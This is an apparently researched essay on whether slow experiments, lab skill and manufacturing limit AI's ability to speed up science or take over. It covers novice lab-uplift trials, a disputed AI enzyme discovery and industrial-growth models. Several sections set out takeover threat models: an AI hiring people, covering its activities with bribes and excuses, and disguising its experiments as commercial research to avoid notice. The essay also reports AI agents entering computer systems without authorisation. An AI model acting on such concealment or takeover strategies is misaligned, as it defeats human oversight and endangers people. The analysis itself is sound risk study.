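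A surrogate would save the most time in testing treatments for ageing, but it is also hardest to check there. Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six clocks, which estimate age from measurements of the body. If the clocks are right, researchers could test a treatment for ageing in months. But all six may be wrong in the same way, since they all rely on patterns in people who aged without the treatment. Nobody has yet shown that lowering a person's reading on such a clock lengthens their life.

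## Laboratory work: what AI help changes at the bench

Even a well-designed experiment can fail if the person doing it lacks skill. In a wet lab, where people or machines handle real cells, liquids and chemicals, beginners usually spoil a lot of material before they get reliable results. An AI without hands has to leave this work to someone else, so it matters how far good instructions can make up for a lack of practice.

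### Skill that nobody writes down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't fully put into words. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. The design was in print, but he found that every team that succeeded had talked to people who already had a working laser.

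Some tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as handling a pipette, the tool biologists use to measure tiny volumes of liquid. People can't learn this skill just by reading. Other tacit knowledge is rarely written down, but an experienced colleague could explain it in a sentence. An AI might pick up this second kind from laboratory notebooks or forum posts.

Poor technique also makes experiments less informative. Suppose an idea has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and the experiment never works if the idea is wrong. If the idea is right, a clumsy researcher gets the experiment to work half the time, and a skilled one 95 per cent of the time. One failure by the skilled researcher lowers the chance that the idea is right to 5 per cent. One failure by the clumsy researcher lowers it to 33 per cent, and it takes four in a row to lower it to 6 per cent. Lack of skill can therefore add rounds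 of experiments to a project even when the reasoning behind it is excellent.

### A trial with 153 beginners

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Few have taken place in a real laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten volunteers, too few for firm conclusions. The largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

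For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. A random half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. The 39 four-hour sessions totaled 156 hours, about a month of full-time work.

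The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Only nine did, 4 of 77 with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At 40 per cent, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, so the trial rules out a gain that large. It can't rule out a doubling from a very low base, because the researchers calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, expresses "some confidence" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*,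 that there was no large effect. That is fair if "large" refers to the number of people who finish, but less so if it refers to the ratio between the groups.

The researchers pooled all five of the trial's tasks, which also included pipetting and measuring RNA, in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect and some harm, but they put the probability that AI helps at 86 per cent. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less trust than one specified in advance.

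The best evidence of a benefit comes from growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, but it is significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had normally passed the earlier ones.

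The beginners' lack of manual skill doesn't explain these results very well. Growing cells takes sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet over half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with that task. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, and the models often got these wrong. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Better models could correct such errors even if users' manual skill stayed the same.

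Tacit knowledge still mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what a technique looks like when done properly. By the end of the trial, the AI users thought the models were less helpful than they had in the second week, while the internet group had become more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Much stronger models have come out since the trial, and people have had another year to learn to use them. But as of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar wet-lab trial with 2026 models, or any controlled wet-lab trial with experienced biologists. The trial is therefore good evidence of what beginners could do with mid-2025 chatbots in about a month, but weak evidence of the most that AI help could achieve.

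### Why written tests gave a different answer

The trial's result surprised people partly because AI models were already outscoring experts on written questions. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* describes a test of practical problems in virology, including some that researchers normally learn about from colleagues. Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in a post by one of the trial's co-authors that o3 outscored 94 per cent of the experts. Participants in the trial could use o3 from the first day.

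The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes similar results from government tests. The best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than experts on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. People without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment if they used AI instead of the internet alone. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean 54 per cent succeeding with AI. The institute also had some AI-written plans tried out in a laboratory to see whether they worked.

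| Task | With AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology problems on paper (TIME) | 43.8% for o3 alone | 22.1% for expert virologists |
| Writing a feasible plan (UK AI Security Institute) | 4.7 times the odds | People with the internet alone |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 68.8% of beginners | 55.3% with the internet alone |
| All three core tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% of beginners | 6.6% with the internet alone |

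One reason for the difference is that the person who writes a test question has already noticed the problem and chosen the relevant details. A typical question in the virology test describes the virus, the cells, the conditions and what went wrong, then asks for the most likely cause. A beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may leave out the detail that would identify the problem. Two-fifths of the AI group in the trial never uploaded a photograph to a model.

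Beginners also have trouble telling good advice from bad. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners written biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and often beat experts, but they did worse than the models did on their own. So even on problems that involved no lab work, beginners didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability.

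Laboratory work also tolerates fewer errors than a test. A model that answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly gets an excellent score. But errors compound over a long procedure, and getting one step in five wrong would usually ruin it. People can repeat failed steps, as the participants did, but each repeat takes time, and they may not know which step to repeat.

The UK AI Security Institute says that in its own laboratory studies beginners "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. It gives no success rates and no comparison with people who lacked AI, so its claim doesn't contradict the trial, where some beginners succeeded in both groups. It also reports that people who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between consulting AI more and success at growing cells. Any such link may only mean that determined people both ask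 more questions and try harder.

### The disputed enzyme system

Experienced scientists can judge and test an AI's suggestions. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from a new biology group of such scientists. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company says its Claude models made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

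The models were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 AI agents searched a database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic says an expert would have needed weeks or months. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Similar repeats in bacteria had led scientists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic named the new system ART.

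Much of the finding came from earlier work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, and that Claude's claimed contribution was to recognise that the repeats and a second protein belong to the same system as the enzyme. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the first laboratory evidence also came from others, who had measured the RNA in infected bacteria for a different purpose and published the data in 2022. Anthropic's team found in these data that the repeats produce small RNA molecules, then confirmed it with its own experiment.

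| Part of the work | Kind of work | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing the DNA in the database | Earlier laboratory work | Many laboratories |
| Noticing the repeats beside the gene | Reasoning from existing data | Claude, according to Anthropic |
| Measuring RNA in infected bacteria | Earlier laboratory work | Another team, in 2022 |
| Linking that RNA to the repeats | Reasoning from existing data | Anthropic's team |
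| Confirming that the repeats produce RNA | New laboratory work | Anthropic's human scientists |
| Finding out what the system does | New laboratory work | Nobody yet |

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that Claude had made the discovery on its own, saying that he and his colleagues had studied the system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had shared its research with Claude, and that he says the new finding matches that work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he adds that his group identified the RNA molecules more than a year earlier, from the same 2022 data, and that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no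 earlier publication describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't demonstrate that anyone took his work. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists supplied more knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

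Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the idea came from Claude. If Mestre's results somehow reached the model, the 21 hours would partly measure how fast it could find something it had already seen. Nor can the 21 hours be fairly compared with the four years, because nobody has said how much of that time was spent on the search. Whoever found the pattern first, it was in existing data, since Mestre's group used the same published measurements. This counts against the strong form of Kelly's claim that the answers aren't in the literature.

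No published work explains what the ART system does. The scientists haven't shown that its enzyme is active, let alone that anyone could use it to edit genes. Biologists took twenty years to learn what CRISPR's repeats were for. They now know what such repeats can mean and have far better tools, so understanding ART should take less time, but most of the remaining work is at the bench.

### An answer in two days

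A case from February 2025 shows more clearly how long reasoning and experiment each took. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about ten years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and they had supported their answer with experiments they hadn't yet published. As a test, they put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI models that propose and criticise hypotheses. Two days later, its top suggestion matched their answer. The DNA acquires tails from different viruses, and these let it enter different bacteria. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no.

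The ten years included several years of experiments to prove the idea, and the AI did none of them. Penadés said that having the hypothesis at the start would still have saved years. If the experiments took four of the ten years, for example, starting with the hypothesis would have made the project two and a half times as fast.

Even this hypothesis rested on earlier bench work. In 2023 the same group had published a paper showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and the AI had access to it. The AI still had to infer that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. The researchers also chose a question that they knew had a good answer, which nobody knows at the start of a project. The case is still strong evidence that AI can save years of wrong turns, because the group's experts had read the same papers and took much longer to reach the hypothesis.

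### Skilled hands for hire

The main objection to the trial with beginners is that a capable AI wouldn't rely on beginners. It could pay a commercial laboratory or instruct people who already have the skill. The trial excluded this by barring participants from sending emails, using messaging apps or posting questions on forums. The results may therefore greatly understate what an AI could get done.

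Something like this already happens with protein design. Outside laboratories made and tested binders that Claude designed, and Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that the campaign needed little human involvement after the initial prompt. Anthropic expects better results if expert designers guide the models. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went further in early 2026 by connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 recipes for making a protein outside living cells. After six rounds, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40 per cent. Nobody had to train a beginner, although people still prepared and loaded the materials.

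Both examples involve standard tests that laboratories run in large numbers. Scripps News quotes Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, as saying that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. An AI would need experienced people for those tasks, and they are scarce and work at human speed. It would also depend on them to notice and report what went wrong, though they would do this much better than the beginners did.

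Hiring skilled technicians could save more time than any improvement in the instructions. Suppose a project has ten steps, each attempt at a step takes a week, and workers repeat each step until it succeeds. On average, a beginner who succeeds one time in five needs about 50 weeks, a technician who succeeds nine times in ten needs about 11, and one who never fails needs ten.

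## Whether slow experiments and factories also limit the danger

In his 2008 essay in The Technium, Kelly advises readers to relax. This can reassure someone who fears an attack by a hostile AI only if the AI would need new technology to do serious harm, and people would notice and stop it while it waited for experiments.

### Harm with existing technology

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the first premise. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that the book's takeover scenario, in Part II, deliberately leaves out any general ability to build things atom by atom. They expect a superintelligence to develop that ability, but they say this guess "isn't critical" to the book's argument, because an AI could take control with a much smaller technical lead.

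An AI could use existing machines and money, and hire people, without first making discoveries in physics or biology. In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could find a service that nearly everyone wanted, rent a huge number of computers to provide it, and need only half of them to pay the bills. He also expected a socially skilled AI to cover its activities with bribes or good excuses.

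Without nanotechnology, though, a takeover like the one in this scenario would probably take months or years. Yudkowsky's earlier story took about a week because molecular machines would do the physical work at molecular speed. An AI that relies on hired people has to wait while they travel, sleep and make mistakes, and every helper is a possible witness. The helpers would also need skill, because even known methods can be hard to carry out, as beginners found in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The scenario also shows only that such a takeover is imaginable. Its chance of success depends on how readily people cooperate and how well they guard important systems, neither of which can be measured from a story.

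### Work that needs no laboratory

Some work needs no physical experiments, and AI has improved very quickly at it. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

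The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a new set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The errors probably lowered the earlier scores. But even if 42 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier had been impossible to get right, a perfect system would have scored 58 per cent, so most of the rise must be real.

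Mathematics moves fast partly because checking work takes little time or money. A program can compare an answer with the correct one almost instantly, and other software can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. A thousand failed attempts at a problem would take less than 17 hours if each attempt and its check took a minute, but 250 years if each were a three-month animal experiment and they ran one after another. Quick checks also help developers train a model on its own successful attempts, so that each attempt at the next problem is more likely to succeed.

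Much of software works the same way, since an AI can run a program and test it within seconds. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Fast checking also helps defenders, who can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. But defenders still have to get the repairs installed, and owners of old equipment are often slow to install them.

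An AI that can't do physical work itself can get it done by people it persuades. Persuasion can't be checked automatically, but an AI can often tell from a person's reply whether an argument worked, so feedback is quick. It can also talk to thousands of people at once. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These comparisons are demanding because the human competitors were experts and the donors gave up something of value. But donating is a much smaller step than betraying an employer, and one preprint can't show how much more an AI could persuade people to do.

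### What lasting power needs

An AI that can break into computers and persuade people still runs on chips in a building that needs electricity, cooling, spare parts, and people to deliver and install them. If the AI drove those people away, it would soon stop working. This dependence on people is a much better reason for comfort than the slowness of experiments. An AI that wanted to survive would have to keep people alive and fairly cooperative until it had an industry of its own.

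The chips would last for a while without replacements. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records a 54-day training period on 16,384 processors, in which faulty processors or their memory interrupted it 220 times. If every interruption had meant a dead processor, about 9 per cent would die each year, and half would still work after seven years. Electricity is a more urgent need, because most data centres have backup fuel for a few days at most.

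New chips would be far harder to get. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from many suppliers. An AI would have to keep this supply network running or rebuild much of it.

But an AI's dependence on people protects them only if they know that something is wrong. Engineers who think they are serving an ordinary customer will keep the power on. The AI could earn money, wait, and encourage companies to build automated factories, which they already have good commercial reasons to build. An AI that doesn't care about its own survival doesn't need a lasting industrial base, and neither does a person who uses an AI as a weapon. Slow factories are therefore a better defence against permanent takeover than against a single catastrophe.

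### Hanson's doubts about small factories

Hanson raised the manufacturing problem in "Whither Manufacturing?", a post of 2 December 2008 in his debate with Yudkowsky. He saw no general law that production becomes more local. People tend to picture advanced nanotechnology as a fridge-sized machine that makes almost anything at home, and Hanson thought they had generalized too much from the personal computer, which had replaced large shared machines.

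Large plants are often cheaper when they process bulk materials. Output rises roughly with the volume of the equipment, but the cost of building and running it rises roughly with its surface area. That gives

cost ∝ output^(2/3), so cost per unit ∝ output^(−1/3).

A plant with a thousandth of the capacity would make each unit at about ten times the cost. Small plants save on transport, offer more variety and can escape regulation more easily, so the best size depends on the product. Hanson added that producers often don't know how they achieve their quality. They pay for skilled workers because they don't know how to automate the work.

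In the comments he applied this to AI, arguing that the less manufacturing is done locally, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needed for a takeover without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky answered that most laboratories already ordered their proteins from outside, so an AI's order needn't arouse suspicion. Hanson objected that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky asked why, since ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, are fairly general factories and can reproduce. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence, because a week-old machine would have to know how to turn a few proteins into a tiny industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

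Yudkowsky and Soares develop the point about ribosomes in their supplement. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can double in number in less than a day. Living things also use proteins to make other materials, such as the mineral in bone. The two-thirds rule describes tanks and machinery, and it clearly doesn't prevent small factories of this kind. But no cell makes computer chips or power cables, so algae don't resolve Hanson's doubt about the step from a cell to an industry.

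The fact that physics permits something also doesn't mean it will come soon. Yudkowsky and Soares praise a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the world's books would fit in a barely visible speck of dust if each bit took 100 atoms. He foresaw the direction of progress remarkably well, but more than sixty years later, a two-terabyte memory card holds about a fifty-seventh as much in a far larger space. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to make such progress much faster, and it may, but the industry in their example grew by building one generation of factories after another.

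Hanson's essay *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, which his post cites, describes a series of increasingly radical possibilities. First, manufacturers place some atoms exactly. Then general-purpose plants replace specialised ones, shrink until they fit in or near homes, and become so cheap that they mostly stand idle. In the last scenario, a plant can copy itself in much less than a year. Hanson considers the milder scenarios more likely, but only self-copying plants would give their first owner a large and sudden advantage. The size of that advantage would depend on how cheap ordinary production had already become and whether designs for useful products were ready. A fast-thinking AI could work on the designs before the first plant existed, so it would gain more from the plant than a human company would.

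Much depends on how long the machines take to copy themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares put it at about an hour for the machines that Drexler describes. One gram of machines would grow to about a million tonnes in 40 doublings, if energy and materials lasted. That would take less than two days at one doubling an hour, and 40 years at one doubling a year.

Commenters on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, expected automation to arrive more gradually. One wrote that small isolated producers were becoming more capable but remained far less capable than connected ones. Another argued that automating a single operation gains little while people still control the others, because the whole line runs at human speed. This commenter expected operators to oversee larger and larger systems until some systems had no operators at all. If automation goes that way, people will have plenty of warning, but they will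 also have built the independent industry that a hostile AI would need.

### How fast an automated industry could double

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an industry could grow. He assumes that AI can do any cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost, and can therefore control robots. He doesn't assume superintelligence or any new science.

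His method starts from tables that record what each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy ore and electricity, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list their buildings and equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Today a new factory is useless without workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If factories could also make their own workers, reinvesting far more would be worthwhile.

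| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, 2017 methods | About one year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under two years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |
| Electricity supply at the start of the expansion | About four years, then another two |

Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, which introduces an interview with Binder, gives a result of roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an industrial explosion after the technology explosion they describe.

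The incentive to build robots would be strong. Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. The robot would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. He leaves out electricity, repairs and computing, but even a robot working at a fifth of human speed would pay for itself in seven months.

A simple model shows why construction delays slow growth less than one might expect. Suppose an industry produces enough each year to build a complete copy of itself, but new plants open L years after it pays for them. The plants that open today were ordered when the industry was smaller, so its growth rate g satisfies

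g = e^(−gL), and its doubling time is ln 2 / g.

With no construction delay, the industry doubles in about eight months. A one-year delay raises the doubling time to 15 months, a three-year delay to two years, and a five-year delay to 2.6 years. The doubling time can be shorter than the delay because many plants are under construction at once, but the first plant opens only after the full delay.

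Binder's tables can miss a shortage of one small part. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that most robot components are not in short supply. The main exception is high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. They currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is 30 times current output, and Epoch AI expects that limit to rise. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years. Ten million humanoids would be 20 times the current limit, though many of his robots would be arms or vehicles. Production of all types of robots combined now doubles about every three years.

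The tables also list what factories bought but leave out what their workers knew. If Hanson is right that manufacturers often can't explain their own success, an AI would have to rediscover some of that knowledge by making bad products first. Binder replies to a related worry, that some tasks may resist automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, they could leave the rest to machines, and output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. This reply depends on people being able to move easily to the remaining tasks, so it is weak if those tasks need rare skills.

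Raw materials seem a weaker objection, since mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth greatly. Because cheap oil would run out, Binder considers an economy based on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. He also argues that if one state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. That is plausible for ordinary goods, but only a few places make advanced chips, and their governments could slow the expansion a great deal.

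### Lead times in 2026

Companies that want more chips and power already face long waits. C. C. Wei, who heads the chipmaker TSMC, said in January 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC's spending in 2026 would therefore add almost nothing to its output that year and only a little in 2027. Micron, one of the three main makers of computer memory, broke ground the same month on a factory in New York State and expected it to start production in 2030.

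Power equipment is no quicker. In January 2026, GE Vernova reported orders and reservations for 83 gigawatts of gas turbines, and it was working towards an output of about 20 gigawatts a year. At that rate, a new customer would wait about four years. Building a turbine takes less time than that, so a rich enough buyer could get one sooner by paying another customer for its place in the queue, but could not do this for the whole world's supply.

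These waits are broadly consistent with Binder's slower figures. In the simple model, delays of three to five years give doubling times of two to 2.6 years. Binder's figure of four years for the first doubling of electricity means growth of 19 per cent a year. That is very fast, but China nearly doubled its electricity generation between 2002 and 2007 with human workers. Doubling every year from the start would be much harder to reconcile with present lead times, since even an AI with unlimited money that ordered a chip factory today would probably get no chips from it for two years or more.

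A superintelligent AI could get existing chips much faster than it could make new ones. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up 100,000 AI processors in Memphis in 122 days, using an empty factory and mobile gas generators. Others had already made the building, the chips and the generators. An AI that uses existing industry can therefore act within months instead of waiting years to build its own.

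### Whether people would use the time

Kelly's argument also depends on the second premise, that people would respond while the AI waited. Failed tests could help them, because a single visible failure may expose the AI. An AI that has to act in secret therefore can't learn by trial and error as freely as an ordinary laboratory, and its errors would compound over the untested steps. The AI could reduce this risk by testing parts of its plan openly as ordinary commercial research, so that people would see the experiments without knowing what they were for.

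A few years is also a short time for governments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They assume that science speeds up tenfold with its physical limits still in place, so slow experiments don't remove this danger.

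Some dangers come from the factories themselves. Binder points out that if output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times the production of its rival and could use that capacity to make weapons. Governments would also depend less on their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. He compares such states to ones that live on oil money, which often ignore their people. This change would be gradual and under human direction, and it would not require a superintelligence or a secret laboratory.

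The kinds of action differ so much that no single answer about physical bottlenecks covers them all.

| Kind of action | What sets the pace | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Neither experiments nor manufacturing, as long as enough computers are available | Good that AI agents can enter real systems; weak on how much lasting power this would give them |
| Persuasion | Neither; people's willingness to listen matters most | Fair: a preprint with expert human competitors, but no test of very large requests |
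| Known technology | Manufacturing when the AI needs large quantities; otherwise skilled people and access to equipment | Mixed: one laboratory trial with beginners, and little on AI that directs experts |
| New technology | New experiments first, then manufacturing | Good for medicines and batteries; poor for molecular machines, which nobody has built |
| A self-sustaining industry | Manufacturing, above all of chips and power equipment | Good for present lead times; weak for doubling times, which come from models |
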